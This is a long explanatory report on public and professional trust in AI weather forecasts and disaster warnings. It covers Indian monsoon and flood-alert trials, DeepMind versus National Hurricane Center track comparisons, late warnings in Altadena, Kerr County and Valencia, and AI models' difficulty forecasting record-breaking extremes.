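In experiments by Logg and colleagues, participants relied more on the same advice when they believed it came from an algorithm than when they believed it came from other people. They did so when guessing a person's weight from a photograph and when forecasting which songs would be popular. Other researchers, asked to predict the result, expected the reverse. The experiments measured reliance rather than trust, by how far participants moved from their first estimate towards the advice. A score of 0 means ignoring the advice and 1 means adopting it completely, so a person who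 first says 100, receives advice of 140 and settles on 120 scores 0.5.

The two findings are compatible because the experiments tested people under different conditions. Dietvorst's participants turned against the model after watching it make mistakes, while Logg's received advice without seeing how earlier advice had turned out. Logg's participants also favored the algorithm less when they had to choose between its estimate and their own. Professional forecasters gave algorithmic advice less weight than lay people did, which made them less accurate. Preferences can also depend on the subject of the question, as the Colombian students mostly chose AI for factual questions, such as the year of an invention, and people for moral and social ones.

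A warning raises both kinds of question. People may be willing to accept a computer's answer on whether the river will rise above the bank by midnight, which is a factual matter, but less willing on whether to leave an elderly neighbour behind. Experienced residents may behave more like the professionals in Logg's research, since they make their own forecasts of the river and have seen them proved right.

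Algorithm aversion, often the first explanation offered for distrust of AI in surveys, fits the Met Office's results badly. Physics-based forecasts also come from computers, and about 80% of people say they are confident using them, even though they have sometimes been wrong since the Met Office issued its first operational one on 2 November 1965. The survey compared a familiar algorithm with an unfamiliar one. Some respondents may have pictured a human meteorologist behind the physics-based forecast, and so partly compared a person with a machine, but novelty seems the simpler explanation.

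The public's long acceptance of computer forecasts also suggests that aversion can wear off, or never take hold, when people see many forecasts and most of them are good. Dietvorst's participants saw only a short run of forecasts. PreventionWeb reports that emergency managers are often sceptical of AI at first but become much more willing to adopt it after using it themselves. The public gets far less experience with warnings of rare disasters. A town may get one major flood warning in ten years, and if that one is wrong, its residents have no series of good warnings to weigh against it.

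### Farmers and the monsoon

Field trials can show whether people act on a forecast when they have something to lose. Few such trials involve disasters, but several involve farmers, who commit seed, labour and borrowed money before they know when the rains will start. A late monsoon is usually a slower and smaller threat than a flood, though a family that plants too early can lose its crop.

Burlig, Jina and colleagues (2025), in *Beliefs, forecasts, and investments*, ran a trial with five farmers in each of 250 villages in Telangana, India. They first asked the farmers when they expected the monsoon, and some expected it four weeks earlier than others. They then offered a forecast in one randomly chosen group of villages and insurance in another, and kept a third group as a control. The forecast came about 40 days before the rains. Researchers in Potsdam produced it, but a respected crop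 research institute based in India delivered it so that farmers would find it credible.

Farmers in the forecast villages had beliefs about the monsoon's arrival date that were 26% closer to the truth than those of farmers in the control villages. The forecast that year was for an average monsoon, which was good news for farmers who had expected a late one and bad news for those who had expected an early one. The first group increased their investment by 0.31 standard deviations compared with similar farmers in the control villages. The second group cut theirs by 0.08 standard deviations, which could be due to chance, but they did plant noticeably less land. Farmers who had already expected an average monsoon changed nothing.

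These results show that average behavior can understate how much people rely on a forecast. All three groups of farmers may have believed the forecast, but one invested more, one invested less and one carried on as before. The opposite responses partly cancel out in the average, so an evaluator who looked only at average investment might conclude that many farmers had ignored the advice. The same could happen in a hurricane if a correct forecast persuades some families to leave and reassures others that they are safe to stay.

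The Telangana trial tested an accurate long-range forecast and offers little evidence about AI in particular. In 2025, the Indian government texted AI-based forecasts of the local start of the monsoon to 38.8 million farmers in 13 states, according to the Press Information Bureau's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Transforming Indian Agriculture* (2026). The forecasts combined two AI models, Google's NeuralGCM and one from the European weather centre ECMWF, with 125 years of rainfall records. In follow-up surveys in Madhya Pradesh and Bihar, between 31% and 52% of farmers said they had changed their planting decisions because of the forecast.

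Farmers had good reason to listen that year. The monsoon reached Kerala, at India's southern tip, by 24 May, much earlier than usual, and the media reported its early arrival, but it then stalled. The Innovation Commission's *Harnessing Artificial Intelligence to Empower Farmers with Weather Information* (2025) says that the AI forecasts predicted the pause three weeks ahead and that farmers received no other forecast of it. A farmer who relied on the news might have sown seed in soil that was about to dry out. The commission's secretariat is based in a University of Chicago laboratory that helped to run the programme, so its account is not independent.

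The 31–52% figure is an imperfect measure of how many farmers trusted the forecast. *Monsoon Onset Forecast Dissemination to Farmers in India*, published by PxD, a nonprofit that worked on the programme, shows that the surveys in both states sampled farmers in areas that had received the messages. Without a comparison group, nobody can tell how many would have changed their plans anyway. Government call centres conducted the interviews, so some farmers may have said what they thought the government wanted to hear. However, farmers who changed nothing may still have trusted the forecast and, like the middle group in Telangana, found that it agreed with their plans.

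PxD's randomised trial in the state of Odisha tests the value of adding recorded voice calls to text messages. Farmers in 57 administrative blocks received both, while those in 61 other blocks received only texts. Since all the farmers got the same forecast, a difference between the two groups would not show whether farmers trust AI.

Fairly strong evidence from several countries shows that farmers respond to forecasts. The Innovation Commission counts six randomised trials, and farmers changed their behaviour in five. In Pakistan, they were less likely to irrigate or spray pesticide when the forecast was for heavy rain. The exception was in Maharashtra, where farmers received up to a hundred messages a month about prices, crops and weather. The commission suggests that farmers missed the forecasts among the other messages, in which case the problem was the number of messages rather than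 distrust.

The commission also describes work by Mark Rosenzweig and Christopher Udry, who found that farmers in India invested more after favourable official rainfall forecasts in areas where those forecasts were more accurate. This is one of the better signs that ordinary people can match their reliance to a forecast's record, though the study was not a randomised trial and the farmers had years to learn that record.

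### Flood alerts in Bihar

The closest test of whether people act on algorithmic warnings in a disaster comes from Bihar, India's most flood-prone state, where Google uses machine learning to predict river floods and sends alerts to Android phones. Fortune (2020) reported preliminary work by Yale University and Google in India in which about 65% of people who received an alert took protective action, and receiving one doubled the chance of doing so. But smartphone owners may differ from their neighbours in other ways, so a randomised trial is a better guide.

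*Experimental Evaluation of a Flood Forecasting Tool* (Jagnani and Pande, 2019) describes the design of a trial in 319 *panchayats*, local councils that each cover two to five villages. Google's alerts went to Android phones in all of them. In 160, chosen at random, trained volunteers also passed on the alerts by loudspeaker, home visit, phone call and text message.

The volunteers made a large difference. In 2022, inland households in their communities were 42.8% more likely to take protective action before a flood than inland households elsewhere, according to J-PAL's *Flood Early Warning Systems for Rural Populations in South Asia*. This is a relative increase, so if 30 in 100 households had acted without volunteers, about 43 in 100 would have acted with them. IDinsight, which surveyed households for the trial in 2023, gives early results for both years in *The impact of a flood forecasting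 tool on socioeconomic outcomes in Bihar* (2025).

| Volunteer communities compared with the others | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| **Extra alerts per household** | 2.40 | 3.52 |
| **More likely to receive any alert** | 26% | 71% |
| **More likely to receive one before the water came** | 45% | 83% |
| **More likely to say they trust alerts completely** | 56% | 91% |

Households in the volunteer communities also spent about 36% less on treating illness.

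The last row of the table compares two groups whose alerts came from the same Google forecasts. Far more people trusted the alerts completely where a volunteer had delivered them. This could mean that people distrust a machine until a person vouches for it. But some of the rise in trust may reflect more people hearing a warning, and hearing it in time to be useful, because households that never receive an alert have little reason to say that they trust alerts completely.

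Delivery was certainly a problem. J-PAL's *Disseminating Flood Warnings to Increase Disaster Preparedness in India* cites a 2019 survey of 81 flood-hit villages in Bihar in which only about one respondent in five used a smartphone, and puts literacy in the state at around 70%. In *Including vulnerable communities in extreme weather early warning systems*, Jagnani and Pande describe a farmer named Jogender Yadav, who got no warning when the water reached his village in 2022. "The river herself tells us when she is coming," he told them. He loaded his cattle onto a barge while his wife guarded their belongings from the roof, and they lost their whole crop. Because Yadav never received Google's forecast, his case does not show that he relied on it too little.

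Yadav also said that floods now reached nearby villages that had never flooded. People there cannot rely on watching the river for warning, because in their experience it does not reach them. A forecast would help them most, but they may also be the hardest to persuade. The Bihar trial cannot separate these effects, because it varied who delivered the message, not whether people thought a machine had written the forecast.

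### Whether stated distrust predicts behaviour

Most research on attitudes to AI records only what people say. Biały and colleagues found that nearly 60% of the studies they reviewed relied on surveys. Survey answers may not predict how people respond to weather forecasts, because people already act on forecasts that machine learning helps to produce.

The Met Office does not yet issue forecasts from AI models alone, but it has long used machine learning in forecasting. Government Transformation's *Case study* notes that much of the technology the agency has used for years could now count as AI, though it wasn't called that at the time. In June 2026 the agency issued a red warning for extreme heat. In a survey afterwards, 96% of people in the area said they had been aware of the warning, and 97% of those said they had taken action, or about 93% of all respondents.

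That figure is hard to reconcile with the claim that the public refuses to act on anything involving AI. About 60% of UK adults did not say they would be confident making decisions with AI forecasts. If people in the warning area held similar views, at least half of them lacked that confidence but still acted on a warning from the Met Office, which uses machine learning. They were relying on the agency, and few would have known or asked which methods its forecasters had used. Americans who prepared for a hurricane in 2025 were in a similar position, since the official forecasts drew on AI models that season.

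The 97% figure for the heat warning is weaker evidence than it seems. People were reporting their own behaviour, and "action" in a heatwave can mean closing the curtains or drinking more water. People who doubt a warning might still take these small steps but not leave home. The forecast behind the warning was also still mainly physics-based, so the result does not show how people would respond to a forecast from an AI model alone.

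Stated distrust is more likely to affect behaviour when people can see that advice comes from AI and have another source to turn to. People can tell that a chatbot's answer comes from AI, but not that a weather service used AI to produce a warning issued in its own name. Distrust could also spread to the official forecast if people learned after a bad miss that an AI model had produced it, and British respondents might then recall their earlier lack of confidence in such forecasts. Neither the heat warning nor the Indian trials can show how large that effect would be. To measure it, a weather service would have to send the same correct warning to two randomly chosen groups, tell only one that AI had produced the forecast, and count how many people in each group left home.

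## The view that officials should stand between machines and the public

Many weather services and emergency managers want the public to keep relying on official agencies, as people did during the Met Office's heat warning. They think forecasters should use the models' output as advice, and a single accountable public body should advise the public. Google DeepMind, which makes the main rival to official hurricane forecasts, accepts this arrangement. Its *How WeatherNext helped the National Hurricane Center* (2026) refers readers to national authorities for official warnings. People can still bypass officials, because Google shows the model's forecasts on an open website and uses the technology in its search engine.

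Supporters of the official role point out that somebody has to choose between models, which often disagree, and work out what a storm's position and wind speed will mean for a particular stretch of coast. *How AI is transforming hurricane forecasts* (Meszaros, 2026) quotes Michael Brennan, director of the US National Hurricane Center, as saying that forecasters translate the forecast into hazards, which are what people really need to follow. A single voice also spares people from having to decide which warning to believe. Speakers at the 2026 weather and society conference gave examples from South Asia and the Caribbean in which, according to WMO, unified and culturally sensitive messages made a measurable difference.

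None of this requires forecasters to be more accurate than the best model, and on storm tracks they no longer are.

### Official and AI track forecasts

The National Hurricane Center checks its forecasts after every season. A forecast's *track error* is the distance between the predicted and actual positions of the storm's centre. *Forecast Verification Report* (Cangialosi, Martinez and colleagues, 2026) gives the average errors for 2025 in nautical miles (one nautical mile is about 1.15 ordinary miles). The DeepMind figures are for the average of the model's ensemble.

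| Lead time | Atlantic, official | Atlantic, DeepMind | Eastern Pacific, official | Eastern Pacific, DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **1 day** | 31.1 | 26.4 | 27.3 | 27.5 |
| **2 days** | 49.2 | 41.4 | 41.1 | 38.7 |
| **3 days** | 81.4 | 66.5 | 52.6 | 45.3 |
| **4 days** | 113.9 | 111.7 | 77.8 | 56.7 |
| **5 days** | 168.5 | 173.1 | 111.9 | 87.3 |

Cangialosi and colleagues describe the model's short-range lead in the Atlantic as slight, but its errors were 15% to 18% smaller than the official forecast's at one to three days. In the eastern Pacific, they were 27% smaller at four days and 22% smaller at five. The official forecast was better by five nautical miles at five days in the Atlantic, but that gap means little because the comparison covers only 59 forecasts, many of them for the same few storms.

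These figures are hard to reconcile with the claim by Wallace Hogsett, then the center's science and operations officer, that the official forecast is more skilful than any single model. The comparison includes only guidance in a form that forecasters could have used before their deadline, so a forecaster who had copied DeepMind's track would have been more accurate, on average, than the official forecast at most lead times. Nobody could have known that in June 2025, when the center had only just begun using AI models in its operations and some of their output did not reliably arrive on time.

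The best figures for 2026 come from James Franklin, a former branch chief at the center, who compiles preliminary errors during the season. Local 10 relied on them in September when it reported a 30% lead at five days. Lowry (2026), in *New Post-Isaias Analyses Show Not All AI Models are Created Equal*, reported in mid-October that a lead remained across all storms in the Atlantic and the eastern and central Pacific. The center published its 2025 figures at the end of March 2026, so its own final figures for 2026 should follow in spring 2027.

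The 30% may not apply to the Atlantic coast, because the combined figures probably reflect mostly Pacific storms. According to NOAA's *Hurricane season wrap-up* (2026), the Atlantic had 10 named storms in 2026 and only one, Isaias, became a hurricane, while the Pacific was unusually busy. In 2025, the model's advantage at five days came entirely from the Pacific.

Forecasters do better on a storm's strength. In the eastern Pacific in 2025, the official forecast of wind speed had smaller errors than DeepMind's at every lead time, and in the Atlantic the two were about equal. Brennan said the official forecast also predicted the strength of Isaias better than the model did. An error in strength can matter as much as an error in track, since a family might sensibly stay for a weak hurricane and leave for a strong one.

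The forecasters in these comparisons had the model's output and used it, so none of the comparisons is a contest between people and a machine. Dan Brown, the center's operations chief, told AFP that in 2026 the center added DeepMind's model to some of its *consensus aids*, which combine the results of several models (eNCA, *AI sharpens hurricane forecasts, but humans still call the shots*, 2026). The official track forecast has improved partly because the model is good.

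The difference in accuracy is also small compared with the remaining uncertainty. The center issues a hurricane watch about 48 hours before it expects dangerous winds. At that lead time, the model was more accurate by eight nautical miles in the Atlantic, far less than the width of a hurricane. At five days, the forecast map for 2026 has a circle with a radius of 200 nautical miles around the predicted position, and a third of past official errors were larger than that. A resident near the edge of the circle faces the same decision whichever forecast is used. The gain matters more to a state government that must decide four or five days ahead where to send buses and generators.

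### Hurricane Lowell and the value of a steady forecast

In September 2026, Hurricane Lowell passed close to Kauaʻi and Niʻihau, the westernmost of Hawaii's main islands. Its track shifted well to the east in the 72 hours before its closest approach, which suddenly made a direct hit possible. DeepMind's model had much lower track errors for Lowell than the official forecast or any other competitor. But Local 10 reported that the model's forecasts at first jumped erratically from one run to the next, while the official track moved gradually east.

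Franklin judged that the official forecast had converged on Lowell's track faster than the model, with steadier timing. Franklin was looking at successive forecasts for Lowell's closest approach to Hawaii, the moment that people on Kauaʻi cared about. The model's lower error is consistent with this judgement because the error is averaged over many forecasts and lead times.

A county can't undo an evacuation six hours after ordering it, because buses have left, hospitals have moved patients and families have paid for hotel rooms. Suppose a forecast model runs every six hours, and one run puts the storm over the county, the next puts it 100 miles away and the third puts it over the county again. Officials who follow each run will order an evacuation, cancel it and order it again, and residents will lose 12 hours and probably some of their trust in the orders. If officials have learned to expect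 such reversals, they will wait for the next run, which also uses up lead time.

Forecasters therefore move the official track in small steps until they are confident that a shift is real. Local 10 says that the center knowingly gives up some accuracy by doing this. Suppose the model's track jumps 60 miles east and the forecaster moves the official track halfway towards it at each six-hour update. If the jump was a mistake and the next run reverses it, the official track was never more than 30 miles off. If the shift was real, the official track lags by 30 miles after the first update, 15 after the second and about 8 after the third, and people on the newly threatened coast get a weaker warning for much of a day.

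Something like this delay may have happened with Isaias in October 2026. Conventional models predicted a track towards Louisiana or Mississippi, while AI models predicted one further east. According to EconoTimes' *NHC Shifts Isaias Forecast East as AI Models Point Farther East* (2026), the National Hurricane Center moved its forecast track east on the morning of 7 October but left it west of DeepMind's. Isaias came ashore near Destin, Florida, about two and a half days later. Lowry reports that DeepMind's forecasts were closest to the actual landfall, and that the main physics-based ensembles were too far west and at least 24 hours late.

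However, that same morning the center issued watches for parts of the coast because some models showed a stronger, faster storm on the eastern side. The center was applying the cost-loss rule, since the eastern track did not have to be the most likely one to justify telling people there to prepare.

The evidence that the official forecast is steadier than DeepMind's is more limited than the evidence on accuracy. Cangialosi and colleagues measured how much forecasts changed from one update to the next in 2023–25. They found the official track more consistent than the leading physics-based models and consensus aids in their comparison, which did not include DeepMind. Brown says that individual models can "wildly flip" between updates, and Lowell is a good example. But Hogsett, who left the center and founded a weather company in June 2026, found the AI models notably consistent during Isaias.

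A computer can keep a forecast steady by averaging a model's last few runs, so steadiness alone would not justify a human forecaster. It is harder to decide whether a jump in the forecast reflects a change in the storm or a quirk of one run. Brown argues that specialists are better placed to do this because they study live aircraft and satellite data to see how the storm is organised. Official track forecasts are more accurate when US coastal watches and warnings are in force, which Cangialosi and colleagues attribute to the extra observations available then. Those observations also improve the models, so the higher accuracy does not show how much the forecaster's judgement adds.

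### Hurricane Melissa

Hurricane Melissa, which struck Jamaica on 28 October 2025, is the strongest case for having forecasters and an AI model work together. A week before landfall, some physics-based models predicted that a weak storm would reach Haiti, while others predicted that a stronger one would move towards Jamaica.

National Hurricane Center forecasters publish a short explanation of their reasoning with each forecast. On 23 October, when Melissa was still a weak tropical storm, all 50 of DeepMind's forecasts showed it becoming a major hurricane. The forecaster on duty wrote that the official forecast would "follow suit" and predicted a Category 4 hurricane, the second-highest level. The next day the center forecast a track over western Jamaica that was off by only 11 nautical miles, according to Reinhart's *2025 Hurricane Season Summary & Challenges*.

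By 25 October, roughly 40 of the 50 forecasts had Melissa reaching Category 5. The National Hurricane Center forecaster wrote, "I am not ready to forecast that intensity yet given the track uncertainty," but added that it remained possible. Soon afterwards the center predicted a Category 5 landfall, nearly three days before it happened. On 26 October, 48 of the 50 forecasts had the storm reaching Category 5, and the center described its official track as roughly a blend of DeepMind's and its own corrected consensus of models. The center's *Hurricane Melissa Discussion Number 24* (2025) records that an aircraft measured Category 5 winds early the next morning.

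Google DeepMind's account makes the model look slightly better than the forecasters' notes do. In that account, the probability of a Category 5 landfall was 80% five days ahead and almost 100% three days ahead. In the notes, it was about 80% three days ahead and reached near certainty a day later.

The forecaster's hesitation on 25 October did little harm, although a critic could say it meant overruling a correct machine. The official forecast was already for an upper-end Category 4 landfall, which could have been the strongest on record in Jamaica. The National Hurricane Center later noted that there was no practical difference between Categories 4 and 5 at landfall, since both bring catastrophic wind damage. People on the south coast therefore already had enough reason to leave their homes. The hesitation would have been much more serious if the two forecasts had differed on whether people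 could safely stay.

Cangialosi, Martinez and Papin (2025), in *2025 NHC Verification Report Preview*, credit AI ensembles and better regional hurricane models with giving forecasters the confidence to predict rapid strengthening. The National Hurricane Center had never forecast that a storm would reach Category 5 while it was still a Category 1 hurricane. In Reinhart's figures, the official forecasts of Melissa's strength had smaller errors than every model's up to four days ahead, while DeepMind's track forecasts were as good as the official ones or slightly better.

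Jamaica's government used the time to order people out of several low-lying communities, including Port Royal, and to open more than 800 shelters. Evan Thompson, head of the country's meteorological service, told Google DeepMind that early evacuation and better preparation save lives. Melissa still killed 45 people in Jamaica, by Reinhart's preliminary count, and did $8.8 billion in damage. Nobody can say how many would have died with one day less notice. The case also does not show that Jamaicans would have trusted the model on its own, because the warning reached them through their own government and weather service.

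### Whether forecasters trust the model

An official who stands between a machine and the public must decide how far to rely on the machine, and can misjudge this in the same ways as anyone else. Google's earlier AI weather models were poor at predicting a cyclone's strength, and Meares (2025), in *How we're using AI to help track and predict cyclones*, acknowledges that forecasters "didn't fully trust them". Google then built a cyclone model with the center's help. By the time Melissa came, late in the season, forecasters had spent months checking the new model against real storms.

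In *Exploring NWS Forecasters' Assessment of AI Guidance Trustworthiness* (2024), Cains and colleagues concluded that forecasters come to judge an AI tool trustworthy over time rather than when they first see it. They interviewed 16 US National Weather Service forecasters about AI tools for predicting severe hail and types of storm. The interviews recorded forecasters' opinions but did not test whether they followed the tools when they should have.

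Many experts remain uneasy about how little they can see of how the model produces its forecasts. Franklin told NPR that AI models are "something like a black box to a forecaster" (Michigan Public, *As the 2025 Atlantic hurricane season ends*, 2025). Brian McNoldy, a hurricane researcher at the University of Miami, told Meszaros that forecasters like to know why they are getting the right answer. With a physics-based model, they can check whether the storm's behaviour makes sense given the winds and moisture in the forecast. They depend more on past accuracy when they use an AI model, and a record of two seasons contains few storms of any one kind.

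Good results could eventually produce the opposite problem, automation bias. If DeepMind's model keeps outperforming the others, forecasters will have less and less reason to depart from it, and an official who always agrees with a model delays the forecast without checking it. The center has some protection because it also uses physics-based models and other AI models, whose quality varies. Local 10's *AI weather models changing the hurricane forecast game* (2026) describes a European AI model that forecast tracks very well in 2025 but showed no skill in forecasting strength. A forecaster who trusted AI models in general would have made serious errors about strength by relying on it.

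### Three late warnings

Critics of officials' role can point to disasters in which people died while officials deliberated, slept or waited for one another. Hurricane forecasting is a favourable case for human judgement because hurricanes allow much more time than fires and flash floods do.

The Eaton Fire started above Altadena, California, soon after 6 pm on 7 January 2025. The weather service had correctly forecast a destructive windstorm and warned of extreme fire danger. Officials ordered the east side of the town to evacuate that evening, but they did not order the neighbourhoods west of Lake Avenue to evacuate until 3:25 am, when houses there had been burning for hours. All but one of the fire's 19 victims died on the west side. In a review for Los Angeles County, the McChrystal Group, a consulting firm, described outdated policies, inconsistent practices and weak communications.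 A fire department employee reported recommending at around midnight that officials evacuate the foothills because of the wind.

In Kerr County, Texas, the National Weather Service issued a flood watch on the afternoon of 3 July 2025 and a flash flood warning at 1:14 am on 4 July. The warning went straight to mobile phones without needing a county official's approval. The Guadalupe River rose to deadly heights within about three hours, and more than 100 people died in the county. The watch had underestimated the rain, but the overnight warning came in time for people who received it and could reach high ground. Many missed it because they were asleep, had no signal or were children at summer camps without phones, and that part of the river had no sirens.

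The county could have added its own warning. At 4:22 am a firefighter asked the dispatcher to alert residents of Hunt, one of the worst-hit places, and the dispatcher said a supervisor would have to approve it. Some residents got the alert about an hour later, others after several hours. The county's emergency coordinator told state legislators that he had been ill and asleep. Both the delivery of the federal warning and the local decision failed. Approving the alert faster would have helped some people, but the alert could not have reached a cabin with no phone.

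Spain's weather agency issued a red warning, its highest, for parts of Valencia at 7:36 am on 29 October 2024. The University of Valencia had already cancelled that day's classes because of the forecast. The regional government did not send an alert to phones until 8:11 pm. About 230 people died in the province. The judge investigating the deaths wrote that the water had overtaken most victims before the alert, which she called late and wrong in its content. The alert told people to avoid travelling, when many needed to get upstairs.

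In this case, both the decision and the communication behind it failed. Much of the deadly floodwater came down the Poyo ravine into towns where little rain had fallen. The river authority emailed the regional emergency centre at 4:13 pm, when the flow was low, and did not email about the ravine again until 6:43 pm, when the flow was enormous. Regional officials blame the gap between those emails. The authority says its sensor readings were available to them throughout.

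In all three disasters, professional forecasters had warned of serious danger hours before the worst of it. The delays came afterwards, when local officials had to turn a forecast into an order or an alert. These delays are evidence against requiring several people to approve a warning, but they are little evidence against having meteorologists check a model. They also do not prove that a machine would have done better. An automatic system in Altadena would have needed to know where the fire was on a night when high winds had grounded aircraft, and navigation apps failed in Los Angeles in 2017 because they lacked that information. The case for automation is strongest in Valencia, because a sensor there was already measuring the flood.

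### When there is time for a person to check

The hurricane center releases each forecast three hours after the observations it starts from, a delay equal to 2.5% of a five-day lead time. In Kerr County, an hour spent on approval would have used about a third of the time between the first flash flood warning and the worst of the flood.

The cost-loss rule can show how much delay a check is worth. Suppose the family that pays 1,000 dollars to leave, and would otherwise lose 50,000, relies on a machine whose alerts are false half the time. An official who caught every false alert would save the family an average of 500 dollars per alert. But if the review made the family late enough to lose a tenth of what it could have saved, the delay would cost it an average of 2,500 dollars per alert. The check at least breaks even only if the delay forfeits no more than 2% of the avoidable loss. Officials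 can easily stay within that limit when a hurricane is five days away, but doing so is close to impossible when a river is already rising.

This sum leaves out two benefits of involving an official. A good forecaster catches dangers the machine has missed, and fewer false alarms may keep people willing to respond next time. Either benefit, if large enough, would justify a longer delay, though neither helps people who are already in the water when the alert arrives.

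Officials can remain responsible for alerts without reviewing each one if they make the difficult decision about when to send them beforehand. Operators of earthquake alerts, which leave no time for review, already do this when they set the alert threshold. In Valencia, the authorities could have agreed months before the flood that a certain flow in the Poyo ravine would trigger an alert to every phone downstream, telling people to go upstairs, without an email or a meeting. They would have had to accept some false alarms.

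## Whether AI forecasts hold up in the most extreme events

An automatic alert is useful only if the forecast or sensor behind it is accurate on the few days when lives depend on it. The usual scores for forecast models don't measure accuracy on those days separately, because they average over the whole world and every day of the year, most of which are unremarkable. A model can improve its average score by forecasting mild afternoons slightly better while forecasting deadly heatwaves worse. AI models raise a further worry because they learn from past weather, and a warming climate keeps breaking records.

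### How the two kinds of model make a forecast

Both kinds of model start from an estimate of the atmosphere's current state. Satellites, balloons, aircraft and ground stations measure the atmosphere but leave large gaps, which weather centres fill by blending the measurements with their previous forecast for the same moment. The result, called an *analysis*, gives the temperature, wind, humidity and pressure at every point on a three-dimensional grid.

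A physics-based model uses equations to calculate how the air in each grid box will change over the next few minutes. It then repeats the calculation from the new values until it reaches the day being forecast. It uses approximate formulas for clouds and gusts smaller than a grid box. A forecasting centre produces an ensemble by running the model many times from slightly different starting points.

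An AI model takes much longer time steps. *Skillful joint probabilistic weather forecasting from marginals* (Alet, Price and colleagues, 2025) describes the design that Google DeepMind uses for its WeatherNext 2 and hurricane models. The model takes in two states of the atmosphere, six hours apart, and computes the next state, another six hours later, in a single pass through a neural network. It then feeds the result back in and repeats the step, reaching 15 days after 60 steps. A 15-day forecast takes less than a minute on one of Google's AI chips.

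The network learns from past weather and is not programmed with the equations of motion. During training, it makes forecasts for past dates, and the training software compares them with what happened and adjusts about 180 million internal numbers to reduce the error. Most of the training data comes from ERA5, a *reanalysis*, or reconstruction of past weather, that the European centre ECMWF made by feeding old observations into a physics-based model. The AI model can therefore learn that model's errors along with its physics.

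The model produces an ensemble of different forecasts by drawing 32 random numbers at each step, which slightly alter the network's calculations everywhere on the globe at once. Because so few numbers influence about 87 million values, the changes tend to form coherent weather patterns instead of random speckle. Alet and colleagues also train four separate copies of the network and take an equal share of forecasts from each, because limited data leave some doubt about which version is right.

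The training score rewards the right amount of spread. The model makes two forecasts of each value, *x*₁ and *x*₂, and the software compares them with the true value, *y*:

score = (|*x*₁ − *y*| + |*x*₂ − *y*|) / 2 − |*x*₁ − *x*₂| / 2

Lower scores are better. If the temperature reaches 40°C, forecasts of 36°C and 38°C score 2, the distance from 40°C to the nearer forecast. Forecasts of 37°C and 41°C score 0, because 40°C lies between them. Spreading the forecasts as widely as possible would worsen the average score, because both random draws would often land far from the actual temperature on the same side. Over many cases, the model scores best when its spread matches the real uncertainty.

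### WeatherNext Cyclones

WeatherNext Cyclones, the model that helped forecasters with Hurricane Melissa, has since beaten official track forecasts at most lead times. Google DeepMind published the details in *Nature* in August 2026 and released the model for anyone to use. It was trained on nearly 20 terabytes of global atmospheric data and an archive of nearly 5,000 past storms (Google DeepMind, *WeatherNext*, 2026). At each six-hour step, it forecasts the global weather and details of any cyclone, including its central pressure, its top wind speed and how far its strong winds extend in each direction (Google DeepMind, *WeatherNext Cyclones*).

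Forecasters used to need different models for a storm's track and its strength. A coarse global model can represent the large air currents that steer a storm, but the storm's strength depends on small-scale processes near its core. WeatherNext Cyclones predicts both from data on a 28-kilometre grid, which Google DeepMind describes as 100 times coarser than what traditional models use. The company says researchers do not yet fully understand how the model does this with such coarse data.

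In tests on storms from 2023 and 2024, the model's three-day forecasts of track, strength and wind-field size were about as accurate as other leading models' two-day forecasts. A county that waits for a certain level of accuracy before ordering an evacuation could therefore decide about a day earlier. These are the developer's figures, and James Franklin, John Cangialosi and Jonathan Martinez, who co-wrote the *Nature* paper, also produce the main comparisons of official and AI hurricane forecasts. The results from the live 2025 and 2026 seasons are stronger evidence, because nobody could have tuned the model to storms that had not yet formed.

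The model produced 50 forecasts at a time in 2025 and 1,000 in 2026. The larger number matters most for unlikely disasters. Suppose a town has a 2% chance of a direct hit, which can be enough to justify leaving under the cost-loss rule. If the forecasts are independent draws, an ensemble of 50 will contain one direct hit on average, but more than a third of the time it will contain none. An ensemble of 1,000 will contain about 20. But a bigger ensemble cannot correct a model that makes every storm too weak, because all 1,000 forecasts will have the same error.

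### The dispute over records

In *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes* (April 2026), Zhang, Fischer and colleagues reported that AI models did worse when the weather went beyond past records. They compared GraphCast, Pangu-Weather and Fuxi with HRES, ECMWF's high-resolution physics-based forecast. The three AI models are *deterministic*, meaning that each gives a single forecast instead of an ensemble. For each grid box on land and each calendar month, the researchers found the highest and lowest temperatures and the strongest wind between 1979 and 2017, then looked for times in 2018 and 2020 that broke those records. The 2020 data contained 162,751 heat records, 32,991 cold records and 53,345 wind records, with one weather event often counting in many boxes.

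Most of the AI models were more accurate than the physics-based HRES model across all weather in 2020, but HRES was more accurate for record-breaking events at almost every lead time. The AI models forecast too few records and underestimated how extreme they would be. Their errors grew almost in proportion to how far an event exceeded the previous record. Zhang and colleagues compare this to a soft cap near the most extreme value in the training data. They argue that the laws of physics still apply in unprecedented weather, whereas patterns learned from the past may not. KIT (2026), Zhang's institute in Karlsruhe, quoted co-author Sebastian Engelke as saying that physics-based models "remain indispensable" for the most extreme events.

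Case studies had given mixed results. In a May 2026 presentation, Zhang and colleagues noted that AI models had forecast the 2021 North American winter storm well but had done worse than HRES on that year's Pacific Northwest heatwave.

Three papers in October 2026 answered or qualified the finding. They agree that the single-forecast AI models predicted too few records, but dispute that this shows a general inability to forecast unprecedented weather. Part of the disagreement is about how to score a forecast.

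### The forecaster's dilemma

Suppose a town has 100 summer days, of which five reach 42°C and the rest reach 32°C. One model forecasts 42°C on four of the five hot days and on two of the 32°C days. Another forecasts 42°C every day.

| | Careful model | Alarmist model |
|---|---|---|
| **Average error on the five hot days** | 2°C | 0°C |
| **Average error on all 100 days** | 0.3°C | 9.5°C |

Anyone who scored only the hot days would choose the alarmist model, even though it was wrong on 95 days out of 100. Statisticians call this the *forecaster's dilemma*. The same thing happens after a disaster, when reporters find the one forecaster who predicted it without asking how many of that person's other predictions were false alarms.

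Zhang and colleagues' main comparison scored forecasts only when a record was actually broken, so it favoured whichever model forecast extremes most often. They recognised the problem and ran other tests. One counted false alarms as well as misses, and HRES still did better. Another used only cases in which both HRES and GraphCast had forecast a record, and gave a similar result. This bias alone therefore cannot explain their finding.

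### Why training on squared error flattens peaks

Many single-forecast AI models learn by minimising *squared error*, the square of the difference between the forecast and the outcome. The forecast with the lowest expected squared error is the average of the possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. Suppose Thursday has an 80% chance of reaching 36°C and a 20% chance of reaching 44°C, in a town where the record is 42°C. The average is 0.8 × 36 + 0.2 × 44 = 37.6°C. Forecasting 37.6°C has an expected squared error of 10.24, compared with 12.8 for 36°C and 51.2 for 44°C.

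The best-scoring forecast is therefore a temperature that will not occur, and it doesn't show the one-in-five chance of a record. If the temperature reaches 44°C, the forecast will be 6.4°C too low, even though the model's odds were exactly right. Averaging also makes windstorms look too weak in the forecast. If a narrow band of violent wind could pass over any one of five towns, the average forecast shows a stiff breeze in all five.

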